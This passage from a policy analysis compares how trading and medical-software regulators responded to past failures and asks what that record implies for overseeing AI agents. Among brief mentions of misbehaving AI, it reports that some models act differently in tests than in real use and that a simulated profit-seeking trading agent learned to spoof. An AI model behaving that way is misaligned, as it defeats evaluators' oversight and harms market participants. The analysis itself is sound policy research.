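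In November 2026, Hall again warned of collusion and volatility, and said agents could threaten liquidity, the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The evidence for collusion still comes from simulations such as those by Dou, Goldstein and Ji.

Two and a half years passed between Hall's warnings, and the Bank was still running simulations at the time of the second. The delay has probably done little harm so far, because few firms let agents trade. But the Bank no longer treats loss of control as hypothetical. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the committee wrote that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control agents, both individually and when they interact. The committee wanted safeguards to develop as firms gave agents more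 authority.

International bodies have mostly produced advice. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, has drawn up 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly, on matters such as testing and handling incidents. In the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), the European Central Bank warned about heavy reliance on a few suppliers. ESMA's February briefing on pre-trade controls is more practical and covers agents that meet the definition of algorithmic trading, but it isn't binding.

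### When the customer brings the agent

A bank that runs its own AI agent is licensed, but the provider of a customer's agent may not be. The FCA asked one of its executive directors, Sheldon Mills, to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030. According to the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), AI systems are likely to initiate transactions as well as give advice, within limits the customer has agreed.

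The first of the review's seven recommendations is to "secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter", the boundary around activities that need the FCA's authorisation. If a saver tells a general-purpose assistant to keep £20,000 in whichever account pays the most interest, and the assistant moves the money every few months, its developer is doing something close to the work of a licensed financial firm, possibly without a licence. The perimeter is a sensible place to start because the SEC took more than nine years from its first proposal to bring fast trading firms into FINRA, and by then those firms had large businesses to defend.

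A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says that the FCA will review the boundary within three to six months, or by early January 2027. Two central parts of UK regulation will stay the same. The Senior Managers Regime makes named executives personally accountable for parts of a firm's business, and the Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The law firm expects the FCA to clarify how both apply to autonomous AI and to publish examples of good and poor practice.

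Law firms' summaries of the review differ slightly on how well existing rules work. HSF Kramer reports that the framework remains fit for purpose, while CMS's *The Mills Review* stresses that it could come under growing strain as AI becomes more autonomous. Both can be true, because a rule can work for an assistant that recommends a mortgage but fail for one that applies for the mortgage.

JD Supra's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services* explains that the review excluded wholesale markets. This is a large gap because it leaves out the trading agents that worry Breeden and Hall.

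No one has settled who pays when a customer's agent makes a bad payment. Some financial institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts, according to Business Quarter. These restrictions protect customers from faulty or hijacked agents, but they also protect the institutions from agents that would move customers' savings to a competitor. The UK Treasury plans to consult on how payment rules should adapt to agents.

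### The CFTC considers new rules

In April the CFTC named the staff of its Innovation Task Force. Mondo Visione's *CFTC Announces Innovation Task Force Staff* (2026) lists the task force's subjects as crypto assets, prediction markets, and "artificial intelligence and autonomous systems". The agency's new Innovation Advisory Committee first met on 20 August with AI on its agenda, according to Markets Media's *CFTC Releases Agenda for First Innovation Advisory Committee* (2026).

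Industry members pressed for faster progress at that meeting. According to John Lothian News, Don Wilson, founder of the trading firm DRW, wanted the government to let AI companies release their newest models as soon as possible, arguing that this would reduce the risk of hacking. Early access helps firms find weaknesses in their own systems, but it also helps attackers unless the release is limited to defenders. It does not affect how an agent behaves when it trades.

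Michael Selig, the CFTC's chairman and only commissioner, has indicated that the agency may write rules for AI in trading and financial advice. According to WatersTechnology's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*, he expects many new products that let people develop trading strategies by chatting with a program, and the agency is already meeting firms that want to build AI into exchanges and trading software.

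Exchanges must already apply pre-trade controls to every electronic futures order, including those from AI agents. A new rule would be most useful if it required trading firms to test and monitor their agents. That would revive part of Regulation Automated Trading, which commissioners from Selig's party voted to withdraw.

### The FDA's grid for generative AI

The FDA went further than the financial regulators in working out how it might judge an agent. Its discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices is dated 18 August, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The paper contains 26 questions and has no legal force. The FDA's introductory page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says the paper is not even draft guidance and does not address whether the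 agency would need new legal powers.

The paper places each function of a product on a grid. According to Innolitics, one axis measures independence in four steps: information that doesn't direct the user, information that does, supervised action, and fully autonomous action. The other axis measures how much harm a wrong output could cause. Oversight becomes stricter as either rises.

The table places three products on the grid. The first is invented, and the placements are illustrations, not FDA decisions.

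| Product | Independence | Harm from a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Program that explains a cholesterol result to a patient | Gives information without directing action | Usually low, since a doctor can correct a misunderstanding later |
| UpDoc, which works out insulin doses from a doctor's plan | Directs the patient's action | High, since too much insulin can be fatal |
| Nolla Health's AI, which prescribes acne treatments in Utah | Acts under supervision, then more independently | Fairly low for most creams |

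Nolla's AI is the most autonomous of the three, but UpDoc probably needs the strictest review because a wrong insulin dose can kill. Assessing both autonomy and potential harm is therefore better than ranking products by autonomy alone.

The grid also shows how a product can become riskier without any change to its software. For example, as doctors in Utah loosen their checks on Nolla's prescriptions, the program moves from supervised towards autonomous action. A regulator that reviews only code changes would miss this increase in risk.

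Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that functions for patients may need tighter controls than those for clinicians, because patients are less able to recognise an error. For example, a nurse might question an insulin dose twice the usual amount, but a newly diagnosed patient might take it.

### Examining software like a doctor

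A program that only marks lung tumours can be tested on scans with known answers, but a generative product can receive almost any question and may answer the same one in different ways. The FDA is therefore considering a "competency-based approach", similar to how doctors are evaluated, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026).

The test would have two parts, which the FDA calls benchmarking and clinical confirmation. Benchmarking would test the product on a set of standard tasks, much like a medical exam. Clinical confirmation would check whether it also performs as intended in care, more like a junior doctor's supervised practice.

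The second part is essential because the chatbots that Bean and colleagues tested would have passed a benchmark alone. They did well on written cases but hardly helped the people who used them.

The comparison with doctors has limits. A medical exam tests a small sample of what a doctor knows. Examiners assume that someone who can treat pneumonia can also do simpler things, such as read a date, but a language model can fail at an easy task after passing a hard one. A fault in a model can also affect every hospital that uses it, while a doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients.

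*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists agentic systems among its subjects. Agents add a problem because they work in several steps, and the chance of an error grows with each one. Suppose a hospital agent takes ten steps to read a patient's record, order a test, interpret the result and message the patient. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the agent completes the task without an error about 90% of the time. With 20 steps, that falls to about 82%. The rate may be higher if the agent checks its own work, or much lower if it builds on an early mistake. The FDA would therefore need to test the complete task as well as each function.

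### Who knows what is inside the model?

Many developers build medical products on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company has trained. They may not know what data went into the model or how its supplier tested it. One of the paper's proposals concerns device master files, which let a supplier send confidential information directly to the FDA. If 50 developers used the same model, each could refer the agency to the supplier's file without seeing the confidential information in it.

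A supplier's file on its model would save repeated work and give reviewers facts that a developer can't provide. But suppliers that don't sell medical devices might see little reason to submit one, and the file may be wrong within months if the model changes. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that the FDA's paper also covers monitoring the underlying model. The file would be much more useful if the supplier had to warn the FDA and developers before changing the model.

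The hardest choice for regulators is how much uncertainty to accept before a product is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. They cannot fully test a product that users can ask almost anything, and long trials would keep a useful product from patients who have no doctor to ask. These are good reasons to accept some uncertainty, particularly for products that act with little independence and could do little harm.

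But patients would lose protection if the FDA relaxed its review before arranging the monitoring. Makers still have no general duty to do that monitoring. The new paper also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal powers it needs, so the agency could again spend years on an approach that requires a new law, as it did with Pre-Cert.

A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA wants to use what it learns to inform future guidance. The FDA took more than five and a half years to go from a discussion paper to final guidance on predetermined change control plans. At that pace, final guidance on generative AI would arrive in 2032.

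### Limits on what an agent can do

Regulators could also adapt the controls they already have. Pre-trade controls need the least change when an agent trades shares, because a broker's hard block checks an order's size and price whether a person or software placed it.

Soft blocks are less reliable because ESMA suggests slowing traders down by having them retype an order's details, which an agent could do instantly. The warnings should therefore go to a person, and be rare enough that the person still reads them.

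Outside trading, a useful limit also has to cover everything the agent has agreed to pay, not just each payment. Suppose a company lets a purchasing agent spend up to £5,000 per payment, and the agent signs a three-year software contract at £2,000 a month. Each payment is within the limit, but the company has committed itself to £72,000. The limit should also be set in a system the agent can't alter, such as the bank's payment software, because the agent may not reliably follow an instruction not to overspend.

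None of these limits would have stopped the 20 funds from selling £1 billion of bonds together. Only a regulator or exchange that can see all the funds' orders could detect the combined selling, and only a market-wide control could interrupt it.

### Stopping many agents at once

Existing trading halts would work on AI agents without changes, because they stop everyone from trading. A switch that stopped only AI agents could be dangerous, and it would be harder to build because exchanges would need to know which orders came from agents. MiFID II requires firms to flag orders from algorithms, but a simple order-splitting program and an agent built on a language model both count as algorithms.

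Even with better labels, switching off the agents could remove buyers as well as sellers, as happened in May 2010 when many firms shut down their trading systems. If agents ever make up a large part of the market, halting all traders would be safer than halting only the agents.

Agents that book travel or answer patients' questions have no exchange that can halt them all, and no shared price whose 7% fall would signal a problem. The closest equivalent to an exchange is the company that supplies the model, which could suspend it for every customer. That might be right if the model had begun sending money to criminals, but it could also shut down a hospital's scheduling. A workable halt would need an agreed trigger and a way to suspend one kind of action, such as payments, while leaving others running.

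### Recording whose agent did what

An audit trail for share orders identifies the broker and the customer. Business Quarter reports that financial firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had.

Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy a fridge for no more than £600. The agent buys one for £580 and adds a warranty at £15 a month, which the customer disputes. To settle this, the bank would need the original instruction, the permission the customer gave and the offer the shop made. A payment record showing the amount and time would not be enough.

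One member of the Bank of England's expert group thought that a language model's written reasoning could help people trace its decisions. Investigators can use this reasoning to decide where to look. But Ren and colleagues' warning about such explanations still applies, so investigators would also need the firm's records of what the agent read and did.

Collecting all of that in one national database could cause the same delays and disputes over cost that the Consolidated Audit Trail did. A cheaper design would put an identifier for the agent on each transaction and require the firm running the agent to keep the detailed records for investigators. Brokers already keep customers' names this way for share trades.

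### Testing before release and after changes

Testing a product before release requires a clear statement of what it is for. Developers can write that statement for an insulin program, but not for an agent that handles whatever its user asks. Regulators could instead require tests of a general agent's particular powers, such as making payments or changing a prescription, before its developer enables them.

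A clean test result also doesn't rule out serious errors in real use. If an agent completes 300 test tasks without a serious error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, an agent handling 10,000 tasks a day would make about 100 serious errors daily. Breeden also cited evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. Staged release helps because supervisors can check early results from real users before allowing the agent more independence.

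Testing one agent alone would not reveal herding. A fund can't include its competitors' agents in its tests because those agents are confidential. A regulator could run several firms' agents together in a simulated market, as Project Logos does with research agents, but it would need the legal power to obtain the agents and staff who could interpret the results.

A predetermined change control plan works when the maker knows which changes are coming and controls when they happen. But an agent can change in ways its developer does not control, such as when the supplier updates the underlying model or a user gives the agent access to a bank account. A plan for agents would have to treat new tools and permissions as changes, even if the code stayed the same. After each important change, the developer should repeat a fixed set of tests and compare the results with those from the version the regulator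 first reviewed.

The developer would also need its supplier to promise to keep the old model available during those tests. If UpDoc depends on a language model and the supplier withdraws it, the company could need a new submission just to keep the software working, because its change plan doesn't cover replacing the model.

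## What the record predicts for gradual risks from AI agents

How regulators handled trading programs and medical software gives some idea of whether they will use the time before AI agents become common.

### How long the rules took

The table covers nine problems from that record. A problem counts as sudden if dramatic failures exposed it, and as gradual if it built up through smaller failures or without any. Each lag runs from the date in the first column.

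| Problem and starting date | Type | First measure | Durable rule | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share price crash, May 2010 | Sudden | Trading pauses, 5 weeks | Price bands on nearly all stocks, about 4 years | Market-wide halts worked mechanically in 2020, but may not have calmed prices |
| Slow tracing of share orders, May 2010 | Sudden | Proposal, 20 days | Audit trail reliable for shares, 11 years 4 months | SEC staff have used it to find suspected fraud |
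| Therac-25 overdoses, June 1985 | Sudden | Machine declared defective, 11 months | None for software in general | All six known overdoses came before the FDA demanded a hardware lock |
| Treasury price swing, October 2014 | Sudden | Trade reports from FINRA members, 2 years 9 months | The same rule, with gaps | Not measured |
| Citigroup's mistaken basket, May 2022 | Sudden | Fines, 2 years | Non-binding EU briefing, 3 years 9 months | Too early to tell |
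| Unchecked orders through brokers, September 2008 | Gradual | Proposal, 1 year 4 months | Market Access Rule, 2 years 10 months | Knight Capital broke it unnoticed for a year |
| Fast traders outside FINRA, March 2015 | Gradual | Second proposal, 7 years 4 months | Compulsory membership, almost 9 years 6 months | Not measured |
| Updates to medical AI, April 2019 | Gradual | Law, 3 years 8 months | Final guidance, 5 years 8 months | About 5% of new AI devices had a change plan |
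| Medical AI losing accuracy, January 2024 | Gradual | Request for comments, 1 year 8 months | None after 2 years 11 months | None |

Regulators took a median of 11 months to introduce a first measure for sudden problems and 2 years 8 months for gradual ones. The durable rules don't follow this pattern. The Market Access Rule, a response to a series of scattered errors, applied to brokers sooner than price bands, a response to a sudden problem, applied to most stocks.

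A visible accident seems to get regulators started, but whether they finish depends on other things. The first two rows are the best comparison because the same crash prompted both measures. The audit trail took far longer because it cost more and involved many more firms.

Regulators could act quickly without knowing who was to blame. The 2010 crash and the 2014 Treasury swing both lacked an agreed culprit, but regulators quickly introduced a control after the first and not after the second. For Treasuries, they had no ready-made control that they could apply within a few weeks.

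Several cases don't fit the pattern. Knight Capital's losses in 2012 were sudden, public and traceable to one firm. The CFTC started work on controls for automated futures trading in 2013 but withdrew its proposal in 2020. The FDA began work on its change plans without an accident to prompt it. The plans were also expected to save companies money, which probably helped, but they still took almost six years.

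Medical-device law is a more encouraging counterexample. Since 1976, unfamiliar devices have by default had to wait for FDA review, so the agency does not need a new rule for each invention. A standing requirement like this applies without delay to any product within its scope.

The table understates regulators' delay in the gradual cases, because it often measures the lag from when an official body first put the problem in writing. Fast traders had been able to use the FINRA exemption without an income limit since 1976, and the lag measured from that year is 48 years.

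Sorting the cases into sudden and gradual also takes judgement. Google's share price briefly fell by 93% in the 2008 incident, which one could reasonably call sudden. Moving that case would widen the gap in how quickly first measures came, and would make the durable rules for sudden problems look quicker too. Nine cases are too few to establish a pattern, though they can suggest one.

### What growth does to a late rule

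A slow rule does more damage when the activity is growing. If use of a type of agent doubles every *d* months and a rule takes *L* months to arrive, then by that time use has grown by a factor of

growth = 2^(*L*/*d*)

The SEC took about 24 months after the 2010 crash to approve price bands. The FDA took 68 months to go from its first discussion paper on planned software changes to final guidance. If companies ran 1,000 purchasing agents today and the number doubled every 12 months, there would be 4,000 agents after the shorter lag and about 51,000 after the longer one.

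| Use doubles every | Growth after 24 months | Growth after 68 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 16 times | About 2,580 times |
| 12 months | 4 times | About 51 times |
| 24 months | 2 times | About 7 times |

Total harm grows faster than the lag. If every agent causes the same small loss each month, the total loss before the rule arrives is proportional to 2^(*L*/*d*) − 1. With a doubling time *d* of 12 months, this expression equals 3 for the shorter lag and about 50 for the longer one. A lag 2.8 times as long therefore allows almost 17 times as much harm.

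The formula allows unlimited growth, which is impossible in a real market. In the Bank of England and FCA survey, 2% of the firms that answered questions about agents had agents that could act with little human involvement. Growth of 51 times would take that share to 102%, so growth would have to slow before the rule arrived. The share of firms with any kind of agent was already 80%, so it could not double. An estimate of *d* is therefore of little use unless it specifies what is doubling.

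The model also assumes that the harm each agent does stays constant, but agents may become more reliable, or their owners may trust them with riskier jobs. The formula leaves out existing law too, although exchanges and brokers already apply pre-trade controls to an agent's share orders. And a rule may fail to work even after it takes effect, as Knight showed.

Perhaps the most serious omission is that growth can change the lag. It could lengthen the lag by giving firms more to defend, as the fast traders outside FINRA had with each year the SEC waited. It could also shorten the lag, because more agents mean more chances of a failure that nobody can ignore.

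### The argument that gradual risks escape

Two papers argue that harm from AI could build up past the point of recovery without a dramatic takeover. Both concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. The history of trading and medical software is not enough to test a claim that large, but parts of the reasoning apply to ordinary regulation.

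*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, which one superintelligent system causes abruptly, with an "accumulative" one, in which many separate AI systems cause limited harms in different places. These harms spread through the connections between markets, governments and infrastructure, and make one another worse. Each disruption leaves society less able to correct the next, until a fairly modest shock causes a collapse.

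Her illustration is set in 2040. Deepfakes have worn down trust, hackers use household devices as entry points, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven attack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, and people cannot coordinate a recovery because they no longer believe official information.

Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by pointing out that today's societies depend on one another much more than past ones did. She cites the spread of disruption during Covid-19. Another objection is that nobody could track so many small harms. She accepts that the model is complex but sees this as a reason to monitor thresholds and run simulations.

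The scenario depends on repairs failing to keep up with damage. Finance has sometimes kept up, as when exchanges revised their trading pauses after August 2015. Kasirzadeh's model allows for local recoveries within a worsening trend, but her paper is a conceptual argument and doesn't measure whether the trend is in fact worsening.

Her point about "risk fragmentation" fits the record better. Separate frameworks for social, catastrophic and existential risks can leave gaps where harm builds up unseen. She proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share data, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole system. The most advanced AI would also have central oversight. The comparison with finance is less reassuring than it sounds, because sixteen years after a crash that spread from futures to shares, the main US audit trail still covers only shares and their options,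 not futures.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, do not need a final shock. They argue that people could lose influence over society even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Their argument has six premises:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly serve people today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems on their side deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because the systems need human labour and thought.
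3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others, for example when a company uses its wealth to change the law.
6. If all these systems drift together, people could end up unable to command resources or influence events, perhaps for good.

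The history of enforcement supports the second and third premises surprisingly well. A physicist traced the Therac-20's software error, an outside trader brought the Sarao case to the CFTC, and a programmer's testimony helped convict Coscia. None of them had the job of controlling automation. They noticed things because they were there, and an office that runs on agents would have fewer such people.

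There is some evidence for the fourth premise too. Byrd's simulated trading program, rewarded only for profit, learned to spoof. The evidence on the fifth is mixed. The futures industry helped defeat Regulation Automated Trading, but industries are rarely united, and a regulator facing a divided industry has allies. Exchanges and brokers fought each other over the cost of the audit trail, and radiologists opposed developers who wanted less review. We can't learn anything useful about the sixth premise from two regulated sectors.

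Kulveit and colleagues also list "governance gaps" among the forces behind the shift, and describe AI as operating in a regulatory vacuum compared with human workers. That description is too strong for finance and medicine, where binding rules already cover trading agents and diagnostic programs. It is more accurate for an agent that does general office work.

Their most worrying observation for a regulator is that the early stages could look like success. People might keep their wealth, the economy might grow and public services might improve, while humans made fewer and fewer of the decisions. None of this would set off the kind of response that followed the 2010 crash. They suggest measuring the change directly, such as by tracking the share of major company decisions that AI makes and the amount of money it spends unsupervised. They also propose compulsory human oversight of critical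 decisions, but expect limits like these to be stopgaps, because firms will try harder to get round a limit the more profit it costs them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback loops in both papers only ever make things worse, and that both papers describe a society sliding towards disaster with hardly any organised opposition. Past technologies provoked conflict, and people changed course partly because of what they expected to happen. He compares this effect of expectations to a bank run, in which a false belief that a bank will fail can make it fail. Public alarm about AI could likewise cause a sharp political break before the technology itself does.

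This criticism is fair but slightly overstated. Kasirzadeh mentions feedback that keeps a problem in check and asks when it would stop working, while Kulveit and colleagues discuss why people might notice the danger and still fail to coordinate. Jedlička's point matters here because expecting harm could prompt regulators to act, as an accident would. The Mills Review and the FDA's generative AI paper both appeared before agents had caused a well-known disaster in their fields. But opposition can also slow regulators down. Brokers' lawsuits helped to delay the audit trail's funding, and hedge funds persuaded a court to strike down the dealer rule.

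### The argument that institutions have time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the main opposing view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to change society profoundly. But they argue that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it, so institutions have many chances to shape the outcome. In slides of the same title, Narayanan gives the timescale as "over decades".

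The argument separates invention, innovation and diffusion, which people often conflate. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example: building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading most law firms to rely on it is diffusion. Each stage has its own obstacles, and a better model doesn't remove the obstacles to innovation or diffusion.

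Narayanan and Kapoor warn against judging AI adoption by the number of users. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. A survey found that most American doctors used AI, but much of that use was for tasks such as writing up dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Both sets of figures are old for AI and predate the wide availability of agents.

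AI has become far more capable since then. The authors say this doesn't count against their thesis, because they never expected capabilities to stall. That also makes the thesis hard to test in the short term. They concede that it might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

Kapoor and Narayanan say in their 2026 update, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), that effects on jobs have been slow so far, but that slow diffusion does not protect anyone from misuse. A criminal with a capable agent doesn't have to retrain staff or wait for compliance approval.

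For misuse they rely on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their best example is computer security. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and the response was better browsers, faster software repairs and payments to people who reported flaws. No single agency wrote a rule that solved the problem. This is a counterexample, from outside finance and medicine, to the idea that diffuse risks always go uncontrolled. But software companies had a strong interest in fixing products that their customers could see failing. The owner of an agent that pesters other people's customers or crowds out other people's orders has much less reason to fix it.

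Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have underinvested in resilience. Resilience requires many agencies to pass laws, spend money and share information, and they describe US policymaking as weak at all of this. They had seen no concrete federal action even on measures supported by people who disagree about AI, such as audits and protection for safety researchers. They also say their original essay should have made clearer that resilience matters for diffuse harms as well as catastrophes.

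Their critics mostly dispute the premise about speed. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* challenges six of their theses, beginning with the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Each side can cite the UK survey, since most of the firms had deployed agents but hardly any let them act alone.

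However, how fast AI agents spread may matter less than whether something forces regulators to act. Slow diffusion gives regulators more time, but it also removes the shock that usually makes them act. The FDA drafted a policy on medical software in 1987 and had time to finish it, but never did because nothing forced it to.

Both camps take accumulating harm seriously and want somebody to measure what is happening, although Narayanan and Kapoor think the harm is unlikely to be existential. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan now propose that developers test an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. Suppose two agents each complete 90% of their tasks, and so get the same accuracy score. One always fails on invoices in foreign currencies, so its owner can keep those away from it. The other fails at random, so its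 owner has to check its work every time.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Financial and medical regulators started with advantages that regulators of many AI agents will not have. They could use licences and registrations to identify whom to hold responsible. Share trading ran through a small number of exchanges, which could halt it and sometimes cancel bad trades. A medical device had a stated purpose that a reviewer could test. In each sector, one agency usually took the lead. The table shows which of these features five kinds of AI agent would share in the United States.

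| What the agent does | Licensed or registered firm | Central venue | Reversible errors | Defined purpose | Lead regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trades shares for a broker | Yes | Exchanges | Sometimes | Yes | SEC |
| Works out insulin doses | Yes | None | No | Yes | FDA |
| Recommends decisions on bank loans | Yes | None | Partly | Yes | Several bank regulators |
| Shops for a customer | Often not | Payment networks | Often, through refunds | Loosely | No single one |
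| Handles any office task | Usually not | None | Sometimes | No | No single one |

The record is a good guide for the share-trading agent. If one caused a crash, exchanges could halt the market within seconds, and regulators would probably tighten the rules within months. The record also predicts that regulators would review the insulin program before sale, but that any later loss of accuracy would be discovered slowly. It is a much weaker guide to the last two.

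Suppose thousands of small clinics use the same office agent to email patients, order supplies, pay bills and chase debts. It makes mistakes in all of these tasks, and five regulators each receive 40 complaints a year about it. If each regulator handles 20,000 complaints a year, the agent accounts for only one in 500 of them, too few to attract attention. Together, the regulators hold 200 complaints about one product, but nobody could see the problem unless they recorded which agent was involved and shared their records.

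*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) finds a deeper difference, which is that regulation assumes a firm understands the risks of its activity and can control them. An agent chooses how to pursue the goal its user sets, so its actions can surprise everyone. Knowledge of the risks is also split along a supply chain. The developer knows how the model tends to fail, a second company adapts it for a particular job, and the firm that uses it knows what is at stake. Some risks appear only when the parts interact, so nobody in the chain knows about them in advance.

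They conclude that supervision after the event becomes a poor way to manage risk, and that regulators should extend some duties to developers and the companies that adapt models. The firm using the agent would still carry the main responsibility. Microsoft helped to pay for the research, although the extra duties would go against its interests as a supplier of AI to other firms.

The diagnosis is right that harms are hard to foresee but too pessimistic about controlling them, at least in trading. Nobody at Knight foresaw what its router would do, but a functioning capital limit would still have stopped it, because the limit applied to the amount of money committed, whatever the reason for the orders. Regulators can use similar controls on agents whose behaviour they can't predict if the harm shows up in a number such as money spent or messages sent. No such number captures the harm from misleading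 a patient or quietly rejecting good job applicants.

In *The Agentic Regulator*, Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) also criticize rules for financial models for assuming that a model stays the same after a one-time check. US bank regulators have since rewritten that guidance but left out AI agents. The paper proposes four layers of continuous oversight: software that runs alongside each model and can block it immediately, controls across the firm, agents run by the regulator that look for problems across the sector, and independent audits.

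The two layers inside the firm resemble pre-trade controls and seem practical. The layer run by the regulator would be the most useful against gradual harm, but it would also be the hardest to build because it needs a constant flow of data from competing firms. The audit trail needed the same kind of data flow and took more than 11 years. The paper's main test is a case study of spoofing among simulated traders, a far simpler setting than a real market.

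Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, suggests what such a system might look for. He argues that the danger to markets depends less on how clever the agents are than on how much freedom they have, how similar they are, how directly their decisions turn into orders, how many rely on the same supplier and how much supervisors can see. Gong expects "bounded autonomy" in the near term, with agents working under human supervision, and the UK survey's findings are broadly consistent with this. His framework is mostly theoretical, and his small empirical study does not validate it. But a regulator could start recording most of the factors he lists now, without waiting for a loss.

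### Payments as a point of control

Agents that work across sectors may still have to pay for things. Peter Denton, who works on payments at the Bank of England, argues in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* that this gives governments a way to influence them. He wrote the piece for the Bank's staff blog, so it does not state the Bank's policy. He points out that payments are easy to count and run through a few large networks, which can refuse them. Banks already refuse payments to enforce sanctions and anti-money-laundering rules.

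His possible tools include mandatory registration of accounts that agents control, limits on how much agents can spend and on what, alerts for unusual activity, and emergency powers to cut off an agent. An agent that loses access to money can't hire people, rent computers or buy advertising. This approach is easier to defend than a ban because governments could relax the limits later if the fears turned out to be exaggerated.

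Registration could help with gradual risk in a way that Denton doesn't spell out. If payment networks labelled agents' transactions, regulators could measure how quickly use was growing without waiting for an accident to reveal the trend. Suppose labelled payments rose from one million to two million a month within half a year. A regulator that expected a new rule to take 24 months could calculate that, if use kept doubling every six months, it would be 16 times higher by the time the rule took effect. The regulator could then start earlier or adopt a temporary limit first.

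The labels would have to be accurate, though. When an agent pays with its owner's ordinary card, the payment looks like one the owner made. Denton recalls a Washington Post journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking for confirmation. A spending cap set high enough to be useful would have let that payment through. The better control is for the bank to require confirmation from the customer in a form the agent can't supply.

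Agents could also use cryptocurrency. Denton replies that they would usually have to convert it into ordinary money eventually, and that exchanges could watch for these conversions. Such monitoring works as long as the people and companies an agent wants to pay prefer ordinary money.

The larger limitation is that many harms involve no payment by the agent. A chatbot that talks someone out of seeing a doctor makes no payment, and neither does a hospital agent that puts the wrong patients at the front of a queue. Payment controls would suit the shopping agent in the table but catch only part of what the office agent does. Denton also leaves open who would be in charge, mentioning central banks, consumer regulators, industry standards and a new authority as possibilities. The record suggests settling this question early, because the audit trail's design and funding were disputed for years.

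### Would a general AI law be stricter?

An alternative to stretching old rules is a law that covers AI in every sector, such as the EU's AI Act. *AI Governance in Algorithmic Trading* (Azzutti, 2024) compares that act with the EU's trading law. It divides trading AI into three generations: programs that followed fixed rules, from about 1980; systems that learned patterns from data, from about 2000; and deep learning, from about 2010. Lawmakers wrote most trading rules with the older kinds in mind.

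Azzutti finds the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems more detailed than the matching MiFID II rules in five areas: risk management, data quality checks, technical documentation, explanations for users and human oversight. He proposes bringing the Act's approach into trading law and grading each system by its methods, its capability and how much depends on it.

The gap between the AI Act and the trading rules is narrower than Azzutti's comparison suggests. The comparison uses Article 17(2) of MiFID II, but the more specific limits on price, value and volume are in the technical standard RTS 6. The two laws also address different companies, since the AI Act's duties fall mainly on a system's supplier and the trading rules on its user. That difference is a good reason to have both, because a trading firm can't document the training data of a model it bought, and the supplier can't set the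 firm's risk limits.

The comparison is partly hypothetical for now, because Azzutti starts from the view that trading should count as high-risk, and a stricter duty has no effect on activities it doesn't cover. His most useful idea seems to be grading systems by how much depends on them, because this would catch an agent that gained authority without a change in its code, as the FDA's grid would.

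### How far two sectors can take us

Finance and medicine are unusual because they had established regulators, specialist staff and long legal traditions before software arrived, and because people care intensely about the harms involved. Many agents will work in fields with less oversight, such as recruitment or office administration. If the SEC and the FDA needed years to adapt, a regulator with no engineers might need longer.

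Regulation doesn't necessarily move faster in a wealthy industry. Its companies can pay for better lawyers, and lawsuits caused some of the worst delays in the record. A small agency facing weaker opposition might finish a simple rule sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that US air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious problems. This suggests that money and visible problems are not enough to bring timely change, even in a field that takes safety very seriously.

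In both sectors, failures leave far more public evidence than successes, so the record probably makes regulators look worse than they were. The table also provides fewer than nine independent tests, because one crash accounts for two rows and the same changes of government affected several rules at once.

Future lags could be shorter than past ones because regulators can copy existing designs for halts, spending limits and staged approval, which is quicker than inventing them. They could also be longer, because the CFTC and the FDA have each lost more than a fifth of their staff since 2024 and the products they oversee now change faster. The lags of 24 and 68 months in the growth model come from two past cases, and the next lag could fall outside that range.
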